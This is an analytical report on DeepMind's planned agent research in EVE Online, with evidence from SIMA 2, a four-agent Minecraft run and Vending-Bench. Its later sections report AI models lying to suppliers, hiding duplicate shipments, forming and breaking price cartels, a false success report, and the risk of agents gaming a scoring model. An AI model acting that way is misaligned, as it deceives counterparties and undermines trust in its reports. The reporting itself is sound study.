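| Every operation, at ten tokens each, playing four hours a day | 3.0 million | 2.9 |
| One summary of 1,000 tokens a day | 30,000 | 0.03 |

Summaries solve the problem of size, since at 1,000 tokens a day the window would last nearly three years. But the agent has to write each summary before it knows what will matter. A friendly pilot might ask in July where the alliance keeps its spare fuel. Nothing comes of it, so the day's summary leaves the question out. In October an enemy fleet goes straight to the fuel. The pilot's question is now the best clue to who the spy is, but the agent no longer has a record of it.

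The alternative is external memory, which feeds only the relevant records back to the model. Google Cloud sells one such service, Memory Bank, which extracts memories from an agent's sessions, searches them when the agent needs them, and can delete them after a set time. Information can be lost at each step. Memory Bank may not extract the question about fuel, or the memory may expire in September. Even if the memory survives, a search for "possible spies" may miss it because it doesn't mention spying. Moufarek and Bolton do not specify which method the EVE agents will use.

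A larger context window would not solve the problem of finding facts either. Google Cloud's *Long context* reports that Gemini retrieves a single fact from within a million tokens more than 99% of the time. But if a decision depended on 50 separate facts, and the model had exactly a 99% chance of finding each, it would find all 50 only about 60% of the time. The agent would also have to notice that the facts belong together.

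Scarr (2026), in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of "Living Games" to the Test*, points out that Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 has a short memory because a limited context window keeps its responses fast. EVE Online updates more slowly than most online games, which send updates 20 to 120 times a second, so an agent has more time to consult its records. This is not always enough time, because a warp scrambler, a device that stops a ship from fleeing, takes effect immediately, according to EVE University.

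### Long-horizon planning

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions whose results appear only after many steps or a long time. Moufarek and Bolton have in mind delays of weeks, months or even years. To learn from such results, an agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused them, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

AI programs had already shown a related weakness in Atari games. MIT Technology Review reported that four games in a standard set of 57 had proved especially tough before DeepMind's Agent57 learned the whole set in 2020. One was Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has nothing to learn from until then.

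Reinforcement learning also tends to favour quick results. A program usually multiplies a future reward by a discount factor once for every step until the reward arrives. If the factor is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%. At one step per second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. A factor closer to 1 gives later rewards more weight, but each reward then depends on so many earlier actions that learning becomes slow and unreliable. Planning in larger steps helps. An agent that makes one strategic decision a day needs only 30 for a month, provided it can turn each one into thousands of sensible small actions.

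Building a Titan requires this kind of planning. Before the eight weeks of construction can start, the alliance has to gather the materials and find a star system it can hold until the ship is finished. It also needs a pilot with the right skills, which take a long time to train. If the Titan is destroyed in its first battle, the mistake could lie in that night's tactics, in the choice of allies a month earlier, or in the decision to build a Titan at all. A language model can easily write a plausible eight-week plan, but if an enemy attacks in week five, it is harder for the agent to decide whether to defend the shipyard or abandon it.

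### Many agents at once

The last capability is cooperating, competing, negotiating and trading among large numbers of players. This is difficult because the other players learn too. A profitable trade route, for example, attracts competitors who drive the profit down, so a strategy that an agent learned from last month's market may no longer work.

AlphaGo Zero's method, learning from games against itself, is also less dependable in EVE Online. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can look for a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which would let it at least avoid losing on average. That guarantee disappears when several players can gain by working together. For example, agents that practise only with copies of themselves might learn to honour every truce, and then lose badly to unfamiliar players who break one.

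An alliance leader in EVE Online might have to negotiate a ceasefire with one neighbour while another offers to share the spoils of a joint attack on it. The leader has to judge whether each offer is sincere and whether the alliance's own members would follow. Betraying the first neighbour might win three star systems now but make later treaties harder to get.

Research on a similar game supports the idea that such politics can arise without designers scripting it. *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life (2013)* used 1,238 days of records from Pardus, a browser game set in space. Pardus has no predefined goals, and its players, on their own, formed alliances and conducted politics between those alliances.

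However, the offline copy of EVE Online leaves out the people who make its politics interesting. It can have the same map, ships and rules, but its markets and alliances will be only as varied as whatever DeepMind puts in them. A thousand agents that run on the same model might share weaknesses, and watching them bargain with each other would teach researchers little about bargaining with people. DeepMind plans to study people and agents together later in EVE Frontier, which would partly address this problem. Until then, the offline work will test memory and planning much better than social skill.

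### What would count as success?

EVE Online players choose their own goals, so DeepMind will have to choose goals for its agents or find a way to judge the goals the agents choose. Moufarek and Bolton don't propose a measure. Wealth, territory and survival are the obvious candidates, and each would encourage different behaviour.

Wealth is the easiest to count, because the game tracks every balance and market price. But an agent that pursues only wealth has an incentive to swindle newcomers or rob its own corporation. It could also get rich just by playing around the clock. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality (2014)*, another study of Pardus, found that an average player's wealth grew linearly with total activity. This suggests that players did not earn faster as they gained experience. If EVE Online works the same way, such an agent could outearn most people without planning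 especially well, so researchers should compare earnings per hour instead of total wealth.

The same study gives some support for using wealth as a measure of social ability. Rich players organised in groups and traded with many partners, who traded with fewer people. It is unclear whether these connections made them rich, though, because people may simply seek out rich trading partners.

Scoring agents by territory would reward conquest. Territory is also a poor measure of any one agent's performance, because alliances hold it and a pilot who took no part in a war still shares in the victory. An alliance might also be at its largest just before it collapses, having taken more star systems than it can defend.

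Survival is worse as the only measure. An agent could survive indefinitely by staying docked in a station, where its ship is safe. It would also score lower for sacrificing a cheap frigate to save a fleet, even though a competent commander would order that sacrifice.

Combining the three would only move the problem, since someone would have to decide how many ISK a star system is worth. Narrower tests look more useful:

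- For continual learning, researchers could measure how much ore an agent mines in an hour before and after three months of combat.
- For memory, they could have a trader cheat the agent in week one and return under the same name with a tempting offer in week ten.
- For planning, they could give the agent a fixed budget and a date by which to deliver a Titan.
- For social skill, they could require two groups of agents to share a mining area that neither can defend alone.

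These tests would make results comparable, but they would also bring back the clear objectives that EVE Online was supposed to lack. An agent could pass them all and still be bad at deciding what is worth doing. That may be acceptable, since three of the four capabilities can be tested well with an assigned goal.

Comparing AI agents with human players, as on the Atari scale, would need care because people on Tranquility earn ISK by selling to other people. The same skill could earn a very different amount in an offline market full of AI agents. The fairest comparison would have human testers play in the same offline copy for the same number of hours.

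### Would a purpose-built simulation be better?

A purpose-built simulation would probably be better for studying one capability at a time. Researchers could restart it from the same moment, change a single detail and see what difference it made. They could also run it faster than real time. At 1,000 times normal speed, a simulated month would take 43 minutes. If the offline copy of EVE Online can't run faster than Tranquility, a month-long test will take a month, and an agent that needs hundreds of attempts to learn something will need decades unless many copies run side by side. The game's thousands of systems and more than 20 years of accumulated features may also make it hard to tell why an agent failed.

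The best reply is that EVE Online makes all four demands at once. In a small simulation, researchers might learn that an agent remembers a betrayal and can plan a factory, but not whether it still remembers the betrayal while planning the factory, fighting a war and adjusting to new ship statistics. If they added all those features, they would gradually be building another EVE Online, without the years in which players looked for loopholes and the studio fixed them. Moufarek and Bolton make a version of this argument when they describe New Eden as a changing world that demands "precisely the capabilities" they want to study.

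Researchers may also be able to measure much of what happens in EVE Online, even though it has no score. *Measuring social dynamics in a massive multiplayer online game (2009)* described the data available from Pardus, another online game: every price to the nearest second, the distribution of wealth, and each player's networks of friends and enemies. A purpose-built simulation could record just as much, but it would have no human society to compare with its results.

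A new simulation may save less money than expected over a copy of EVE. In one of the studio's trials, a test server with three nodes, or server units, handled 500 players changing their ships' appearance at once. Tranquility, EVE's main server, has 230 nodes. The trial was far simpler than running a whole economy, but it suggests that a copy for a few hundred agents need not be enormous. The AI models could easily cost more than the servers. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* gives an estimated token bill of $520 for that run, or just under $5 per agent per hour. At that rate, 500 agents playing nonstop for 30 days would cost about $1.7 million. They would cost about the same to run in a purpose-built world if they made as many decisions there.

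DeepMind also hopes to develop new kinds of play with the studio, which gives it a reason to want a real game. A laboratory simulation might test memory better, but people wouldn't play it for fun.

It is harder to know how far success in EVE Online would carry over to anything else. The 2009 Pardus study cautioned that online players are not obviously a representative sample of real societies. Players take risks with a spaceship that they would not take with their savings, and they can betray a business partner in the game without being sued. Moufarek and Bolton point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as proof that game research can be useful elsewhere. But that research gave AlphaFold general methods and a team's experience, and AlphaGo itself never learned to predict protein structures. An agent that ran a successful alliance in EVE Online would likewise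 still have to be tested on any other task.

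## What will DeepMind do on the offline servers, and does it affect players?

DeepMind will start by testing AI agents in a copy of EVE Online that has no connection to Tranquility, the server people play on, so the agents can't affect the live game. Players of EVE Frontier are more likely to notice the research, because DeepMind plans to study people and agents together in that game next. EVE Online already has one AI feature that DeepMind links to the partnership, a help tool called Aura Guidance.

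### The offline copy

In its May announcement, Fenris Creations said that DeepMind would use an offline version of EVE Online on a local server "to test and evaluate models in a controlled setting". Pétursson told players that this "initial research" would have no connection to Tranquility, the game's live server, so an agent's trades in the offline copy would not change prices there. His assurance covers only the first stage of research.

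It is less clear who runs the copy, since a "local" server could be at Fenris or at Google. The President of Iceland's *Artificial intelligence, virtual worlds and human society* (2026), a news item about her speech at Fanfest, refers to a "specially designed version of the EVE Online game, operated by Fenris Creations". That could mean Fenris operates the special version, or just that it operates EVE Online. If Fenris runs the copy, DeepMind may never need the server software, but if Google runs it, Fenris has presumably handed that software over.

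The announcement mentioned testing models but not training them. Training changes a model based on the results of its play, rather than only measuring how well a finished model does. Rock Paper Shotgun wrote that DeepMind would be training its agents on the offline version, and PC Gamer's *CCP Games is no more* called it a "training ground". The reporters are probably right, because continual learning would be hard to study in agents that don't learn during the experiment.

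### From offline EVE Online to live games

Moufarek and Bolton set out the order of the research in August:

1. Agents play in the offline copy of EVE Online.
2. The research moves to EVE Frontier, where DeepMind wants to study how people and agents can coexist.
3. "Only when capabilities are mature" would the partners consider bringing them to EVE Online and EVE Vanguard.

They gave no dates and didn't explain what "mature" means or who would decide. The third stage may never happen. Pétursson told Garratt that the partners still "have to figure out the boundaries" and that the AI has to learn the basics first, which takes people a while too. He expects the collaboration to produce published papers, so outsiders may be able to judge the agents' progress.

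EVE Vanguard players have to aim and take cover, so an agent would have much less time to think than in EVE Online. Moufarek and Bolton want to study agents that can handle both split-second tactics and strategy across a galaxy. According to The Nosy Gamer's *Highlights From The EVE Fanfest 2026 Keynote* (2026), the studio planned to introduce the first economic links between the two games with Vanguard's July 2026 alpha test. If those links grow, agents that collect salvage in Vanguard could affect prices in EVE Online without entering it.

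EVE Frontier would add rules that change, because its players can build and program structures called Smart Assemblies. According to the EVE Frontier website, one of these, a storage unit, works as a chest, but its owner can turn it into a quest giver, a bounty system or an arcade machine. Suppose an agent keeps its fuel in someone's chest, and the owner reprograms the chest to charge for withdrawals. The agent has to notice the new rule, decide whether the fee is worth paying and perhaps look for another chest.

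DeepMind couldn't prepare its agents for every such change, because outsiders can add features to Frontier without the studio's permission. Garratt reported that a recent hackathon drew 800 participants and 128 projects.

Frontier's game director, who uses the name FC Goodfella, wants AI to face the same constraints and risks as people, according to BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier’s game director is thinking about AI agents*. A drone would need energy, and a scout would have to explore to learn what was nearby. Fenris has also made flying and fighting so demanding that a person will struggle to multi-box, or control several characters at once.

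That last measure would do little to restrain AI agents, because a company can run a separate model for every ship, while a person has only so much attention. Fuel costs would limit a fleet of agents better, though agents running around the clock could spend more hours earning the fuel. The stakes may be higher in Frontier than in EVE Online, because if Frontier's tokens acquire a market price, agents could compete with people for things worth real money.

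The studio has run at least one trial of its own. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* describes how the studio tested AI pilots in a 320-kilometre race through the game. It is unclear whether DeepMind took part.

Frontier's players would also become research subjects, and Moufarek and Bolton didn't explain how players would find out. If every agent were labeled, players could avoid the ones they disliked, but they might also gang up on agents or try to trick them. Without labels, people would behave more naturally, but some would spend weeks befriending a machine they took for a person. DeepMind could ask for volunteers and tell them that some pilots are agents without saying which.

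Frontier's players may also react differently from EVE Online's. PC Gamer's *EVE Online's survival spinoff Frontier is a hardcore space sim* admired the game's modding system but reported that many EVE Online players had asked why they should play a "crypto spinoff". The people who join anyway are probably more open to new technology, so even if they get along well with agents, a veteran alliance on Tranquility might not. This stage also depends on an unfinished game whose development team lost nine positions in November, according to The Nosy Gamer.

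### How do you fill a world without players?

An agent can learn basics such as docking, mining and reading the map in an empty world. But to sell its ore, it needs a buyer, and on Tranquility that buyer is usually another player. Neither company has disclosed what will replace players on the offline servers, so the options below are inference.

The simplest choice is scripted characters, which follow rules a programmer wrote in advance. EVE Online already has computer-controlled pirates and police, and DeepMind could add traders. They would cost little to run and behave the same way in every experiment, which makes results easy to compare. But an agent can learn the script. Suppose a scripted trader pays 100 ISK for the first unit of ore each day and lowers its price by 1% after every sale. If a unit costs the agent 50 ISK to mine, it should sell 69 units every day and stop, because the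 seventieth would fetch slightly less than 50 ISK. A human trader might notice the pattern and hold out for the lowest price the agent will accept, or send a friend to rob the agent on its way to market.

DeepMind could instead fill the copy with AI agents. One online space game, SpaceMolt, already has only AI agents as players. Bristows' *Do we have lift-off?* describes these agents as competing for resources and potentially building space empires. In EVE Online, such agents could raise their prices when ore ran short and join forces against a rival. Researchers could watch a treaty form and collapse over several months without recruiting anyone.

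DeepMind could use several different models and give the agents conflicting goals so that they don't all share the same weaknesses. It would still need people to check whether the agents behaved like humans.

Records of real play offer two more options. The easier one is to replay old market prices, which would let an agent trade in a realistic market as long as its own trades were small. But if it bought half the minerals in a region, real sellers would raise their prices, while the replayed prices would stay the same.

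The more ambitious option is to train models to predict what a player would do in a given situation, so that the models could respond to the agent as a player might. They would probably handle common events well, such as a competitor offering a lower price, because the records would contain many examples. They would be least reliable when an agent did something no player had tried, which is when researchers would most want a believable reaction.

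Finally, DeepMind could invite human testers. They would give the best evidence about trust, deception and bargaining, but DeepMind would need many of them to keep a persistent world busy. If each tester played four hours a day, it would need 600 to have 100 online around the clock. Their incentives would also differ from those of players on Tranquility, because testers who know that the studio will soon wipe the server have little reason to keep promises. Paying them according to how well they did over several months would help, but it would make the experiment slow and expensive.

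| What fills the copy | Does it react to the agent? | Is it the same in every run? | Does it need records of real play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters | Only by fixed rules | Yes | No |
| Other AI agents | Yes | No | No |
| Replayed market prices | No | Yes | Yes, but only market data |
| Models that imitate players | Yes, most reliably in familiar situations | Not exactly | Yes, in detail |
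| Invited testers | Yes | No | No |

DeepMind seems most likely to use a mixture of scripted characters, AI agents and human testers. Scripted characters would be good enough while agents learn to mine and trade, and other agents could then provide competition. A few dozen testers could join for short experiments, such as a week of treaty negotiations, without having to sustain a whole economy. Moving to Frontier would eventually give DeepMind more human players than it could easily recruit.

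The copy's starting state also matters. Fenris could begin with empty markets or with a snapshot of Tranquility, including its stations, stockpiles and prices. A snapshot would give agents a rich world on the first day, but its alliances would have no members to defend their territory, so agents might learn that conquest is easy.

### Screen and mouse, or a programming interface?

DeepMind's agents could play through the screen, as people do, or through a programming interface, which lets one program send commands directly to another. DeepMind's SIMA agent plays through the screen and needs no access to a game's code. Moufarek and Bolton did not say that the EVE agents would work the same way. Hassabis named SIMA in the May announcement, but Fenris, as a partner in this research, could build an interface if DeepMind wanted one.

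Whether an agent plays through the screen or an interface would change what the experiments measure. To buy 1,000 units of ore through the screen, it has to open the market window, find the item, read the prices, type the quantity and confirm. Misreading one digit could make it pay ten times too much. Through an interface, it could send one command with the item, the quantity and the highest price it would accept. It would have fewer images to process, which would leave more of its context window for last month's trades.

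An interface could also give an agent unfair advantages. The agent might receive the exact position of every ship in a battle and order a hundred of its own to fire in the same second, which could let it win without planning better than its opponents. Researchers can prevent this by sending the agent only what a player could see and capping its commands per minute.

Screen control is also useful outside EVE Online, because an agent that relied on a special EVE interface would have to learn new controls for every other game. Moufarek and Bolton want a general agent that works with existing games without changes to their code and could test new versions of a game or accompany a player.

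An interface therefore looks better for long offline tests of memory and planning, while screen control looks better for studies in which agents meet people. Frontier also allows agents to act by writing code. Players at the hackathon already used AI to help them build modifications, according to BlockchainGamer.biz. An agent could program a storage unit to buy and sell fuel while the agent explored elsewhere. This would change the world for everyone nearby, so a mistake in the code could make other players lose their fuel.

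### Will DeepMind train on what players do?

The headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG*, suggested that the research would affect players. The article, which drew on a Bloomberg report, said that Google would use data from the game and that the first research would "look at player behavior on isolated servers". That is hard to reconcile with an offline copy of the game, which has no players. To study player behaviour there, DeepMind would have to bring in either people or records of what people did elsewhere.

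Fenris did not announce that it would supply such records. In May it described a place to test models, and Pétursson told players only that the research would happen in offline copies. The headline goes further than the studio's statements. It may have come from a loose reading of Pétursson's phrase about intelligence in "player-driven systems", which describes EVE Online's type of game.

But those statements don't rule it out either. A server can have no connection to Tranquility and still hold old chat messages, trades and fleet movements copied from it. In August, Moufarek and Bolton again described the copy as separate from live players and did not mention past records. After watching the Fanfest keynote, The Nosy Gamer imagined DeepMind learning a lot from the game's "massive database of player interactions". That was a player's guess about what would be useful, and a sensible one, since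 the original AlphaGo learned partly from human games.

The privacy risk depends on the kind of data, because private messages could reveal far more about a player than average mineral prices would. Iceland applies the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, so Fenris would need a legal basis for sharing data that could identify players, and would have to tell them what kinds of organisation receive it. Anonymous records fall outside the regulation, but deleting the names may not make EVE Online's records anonymous. Someone could still trace a record of a Titan's destruction in M2-XFE to its pilot, because players publish detailed lists of such losses.

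Fenris could usefully clarify whether DeepMind receives chat, market or movement records, whether it may train models on them, and whether players can refuse.

### Aura Guidance

In one case, players' chat messages have already reached a Google model. Aura Guidance, a chat tool in EVE Online, answers beginners' questions using old conversations from Rookie Help, a channel where experienced players and volunteers help new ones. Moufarek and Bolton wrote that it uses Gemini and presented it as something the collaboration had "already delivered".

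However, CCP Games (2026) launched Aura Guidance on 17 February, 11 weeks before the partnership became public, and named neither Google nor Gemini in the announcement. The studio had formed the team behind it around the time of the previous year's Fanfest, according to EVE Online's *EVE Evolved* (2026). The two companies may have been working together before May, or the studio may have started as an ordinary Gemini customer, or it may have switched to Gemini later. In any case, Aura Guidance did not come out of the research on the offline copy.

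The team first analysed 5.8 million Rookie Help messages from January to September 2025. It found 706,000 genuine questions, but the most common one appeared only 176 times, or 0.025% of those questions. A page of frequently asked questions would therefore have helped very few people. Many beginners also asked things like "What do you mean?", because the answers they got contained more terms they didn't know.

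To build the tool, the studio's software looked for questions that might help other players and checked the next ten messages for a proper answer. If it found one, it rewrote the question and answer in general terms, removed names and links, and stored the result. The collection had tens of thousands of entries at launch.

When a beginner asks a question, the software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds stored questions with similar numbers. A language model writes a reply from the matching answers and details of the player's situation, such as the ship they are flying and their recent deaths. The model never receives the player's original question, which makes it harder to manipulate. If the software finds no close match, it sends the player to Rookie Help.

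The launch announcement described the tool as "trained on" the messages and quoted its executive producer, Snorri Árnason, as saying that it was "not generative AI". Neither description fits well. According to the developers, the tool looks up old answers, which doesn't require training a model on them, and uses a language model to write new text, which is what people usually mean by generative AI. It once invented a ship called the Albatross. Árnason was probably trying to reassure players that the tool would not make art or game content, since he mentioned both in the same sentence.

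The tool draws on public help messages, which is much narrower than training DeepMind's agents on player actions. The studio removed names before storing the messages. Still, players wrote them to help beginners, months before the studio announced the tool. The developers also expect to give the tool access to more information about players' characters over time.

The studio launched Aura Guidance as an experiment, randomly giving some new players the tool and others the usual introduction to see which group was more likely to keep playing. It promised to shut the tool down if it made no difference. In August, Moufarek and Bolton credited the tool with "real player value", but they did not report how many more new players had stayed.

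## How well do AI agents cope with worlds like this?

Google DeepMind and Fenris Creations appear to have published no results from agents in EVE Online as of early December 2026. Moufarek and Bolton set out the research plan in August without reporting how any agent had performed. The evidence therefore comes from other worlds, where agents have followed short instructions in unfamiliar 3D games, finished a game that took them more than a day, and run simulated businesses for a year against rivals. No agent has yet done all of this in one world, and the largest group in these tests had four agents playing together.

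### SIMA 2 plays from the screen

Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, its general agent for 3D games, on 13 November 2025, and the paper *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) described it in detail a month later. Moufarek and Bolton belong to the SIMA Team, so the agents in EVE Online may well build on SIMA 2.

SIMA 2 sees the game only through the screen and gets no hidden information, such as an object's exact position. It outputs text, which software converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It can also reason in words before acting. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there.

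The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a faster but less capable Gemini model, and trained it to imitate recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one person gave instructions while another played, which showed the model how words relate to actions. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the test tasks and the stronger Gemini Pro only 7.0%.

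In games it had trained on, including the space games No Man's Sky and Space Engineers, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. But the tasks were short, and some gave players as little as three seconds. Human scores in combat rose substantially when the team removed the time limits. SIMA 2 was weakest in combat and resource gathering. Hunting a deer in Valheim, a Viking survival game, for example, means creeping up from downwind and striking quickly. Quick reactions would matter more in EVE Vanguard than in EVE Online.

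The team tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had kept out of the agent's training. In Minecraft, a survival game in a world made of blocks, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types out of 50, while its predecessor managed two. In ASKA, another Viking game, it again beat its predecessor. People who had never played these games completed roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The 19% can't be compared directly with SIMA 2's 26 types, which are not a success rate. The SIMA Team also warns against reading much into comparisons between people and the agent, because people tended to run out of time and the agent to explore badly.

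In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor there, called real-time play from images alone "hard mode". He noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded.

SIMA 2 can also learn a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another scores video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the team trains the agent on the scored attempts. At first, SIMA 2 reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. In a separate trial with a wider range of practice tasks, it learned enough to build a shelter within an hour, although a person still told it what to do next. An agent trained on one model's scores may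 learn to get high scores from that model rather than to play well. The team reduced this risk by matching the scoring to human preferences.

Learning to play weakened some of the model's other abilities. After both stages of training, its score was about 8% lower than the original model's on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and nearly 20% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the science result. The losses would probably have been larger if the team hadn't mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay, a form of the usual remedy for catastrophic forgetting.

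SIMA 2 has a short memory and, its team acknowledges, also struggles with very long tasks. One partial solution is to have Gemini Pro direct it. Gemini Pro periodically reviews the recent video, gives SIMA 2 its next instruction and writes a summary for its own later use. Together they built a campfire from an illustrated guide, a much simpler task than building a Titan in EVE Online.

### Four agents beat Minecraft

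A team of agents has since worked towards one goal for more than a day. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents at Google DeepMind defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. To reach it, players have to make tools, collect materials in a fiery underworld called the Nether, and use those materials to find and open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

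All four agents ran on the Gemini 4 Argon model and started in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty. Their instructions described the goal in one paragraph and contained no strategy. They also had general instructions to check their results, build reusable tools, record lessons and report honestly. A fifth agent watched for cheating and found none.

Each agent acted by writing short JavaScript programs, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, ran each program and returned text about the character's health, position and belongings, or an error message. The agent read this text instead of looking at a screen, then wrote the next program. Half of the programs finished within about 34 seconds.

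The agents talked through the game's chat and kept two sets of notes, one private and one for the whole team. Their software compressed the context whenever it grew too long, so anything they needed to remember, such as an unfinished job, had to be in the notes.

Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour. Another, auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute, and the team soon settled into roles. The agent gyldenia looked for food and supplies, bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick made tools and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether. The team opened the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

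The next stage went less smoothly. The team needed blaze powder to make Eyes of Ender, which lead players to the portal and open it. Bringing the powder home took more than six hours, partly because janesick burned to death while carrying twelve units of it. Later, auratian drowned with all twelve finished Eyes. A dead player's dropped items disappear after a few minutes, so janesick and auratian sent bulicame the exact location and the deadline. Bulicame collected all twelve Eyes with two and a half minutes left.

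The agents also learned from their mistakes. After a monster's fireball destroyed some dropped items, auratian posted a rule for the team, and janesick added the cause and a fix two minutes later. When gyldenia found a fault in the way Mineflayer crafted items, it warned the others, and all four agents included a function with the fix in their programs, 655 in total. When one of auratian's programs reported a success that had not happened, auratian retracted the report two minutes later.

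The agents spent nearly 14 of the 27 hours on the dragon, which killed them 69 times. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health, but the team worked this out only about 21 hours into the run, more than seven hours after opening the portal. This is surprising, because Gemini 4 Argon learned a great deal about Minecraft in training and many human players know about the crystals. Each agent could also search the web, but nothing in the team's chat suggests that any of them looked up the dragon. An agent in EVE Online could likewise have read every guide to the game and still fail to recall the relevant advice during a war.

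Once they understood the problem, the agents climbed stacks of dirt and destroyed the crystals one by one. They killed the dragon 39 minutes after destroying the last crystal, and 27 hours and 14 minutes after their first program. By then they had written 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error.

They had also died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes per agent. Death is often a small setback in Minecraft, because players return to their beds and can fetch their belongings. The agents even jumped to their deaths on purpose to leave the End and reset the dragon. In EVE Online, an agent would lose a ship with each death, and at this rate it would soon run out of money unless it flew the cheapest ships.

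Faldor and colleagues list several other reasons for caution:

- Mineflayer reported the exact blocks around each character, including those behind solid rock, and even the dragon's internal state. Playing from the screen, as SIMA 2 does, is much harder.
- On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player.
- The model already knew the game, so the run did not test how agents cope with one they have never encountered.
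- This was a single run, so nobody knows how often the team would succeed. The server also restarted six times.

A typical person needs about 45 hours to finish Minecraft, according to a player survey site that the researchers cite. The agents took 27 hours as a team, but their combined playing time was 109 hours. Tokens for the run cost about $520 at introductory prices and would cost $1,040 at the standard rate.

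Faldor and colleagues mention a hobby project in which a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 had also beaten the dragon, in September, on Normal difficulty. That agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, whereas DeepMind's agents had to write their own programs. The difference matters for EVE Online because the game is very large, and an agent that relied on ready-made tools would need someone to build one for every activity.

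### A simulated year in business

The Minecraft agents had no rival team, and no one tried to cheat them. Business simulations come closer to EVE Online's markets, but most involve only one business. *AutoVend* (2026) lists earlier tests with a single online shop, a single supermarket and a single vending machine. Other tests simulate markets with many agents, but these typically end once a task, conversation or sale is complete.

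Vending-Bench Arena, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, is an exception. It grew out of a simpler test with one agent, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each job was easy, but the models' performance often got worse over time.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the job harder. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. It can also take notes and set reminders. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. If it can't pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends.

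In the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September results for three language models. Each played alone six times, and then all three competed in four games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two | Difference |
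|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Every model earned less when three machines competed for the same customers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score for a model playing alone, $15,515. Andon Labs calculates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, about four times as much.

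Small differences between these scores may be luck. Language models also play the suppliers, and *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the suppliers' replies vary from run to run. A model might meet a generous supplier in one game and a stubborn one in the next. The results are also hard to confirm independently. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, for instance, takes its figures from Andon Labs' own leaderboard.

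The agents can keep a business going for a year, but they often do so dishonestly. Andon Labs found that all three models in the September test had lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 relied on notes to stay consistent and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into them, which made its dishonesty persist.

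An earlier Arena game produced a betrayal that EVE Online players would recognise. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had begun to coordinate prices by email. According to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quoted, they were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 for a chance to take their customers.

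This shows that agents can make and break agreements without a script, but not that they do it well over a long period. In EVE Online, the other two might warn the whole market about GPT-5.6 Sol, refuse to trade with it for years or hire pirates to attack its ships. A vending machine's owner has few ways to take revenge apart from cutting prices.

Models also differ in how willing they are to collude. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered the idea about thirty times and always rejected it. If DeepMind fills its copy of EVE Online with agents, its results may therefore depend heavily on which models it picks, even if the map and rules stay the same.

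Andon Labs has also tested AI models on running real businesses, with worse results. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the models came up with their own ideas for 15 online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 in starting capital for each business.

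GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. Few people could make a new company profitable in 77 hours, so the losses mean little. The ranking is more useful as a warning about scores, because a model came first without selling anything.

### How these tests compare with EVE Online

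| Test | Duration | Participants | Opponents | Goal | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Seconds to about an hour | One agent | Computer-controlled creatures | Follow a person's or model's instructions | Screen, keyboard and mouse |
| Minecraft run | 27 hours | Four agents on one team | Computer-controlled monsters | Kill the dragon | Programs |
| Vending-Bench Arena, September 2026 | One simulated year | Three agents | Each other | Highest bank balance | Software tools and email |
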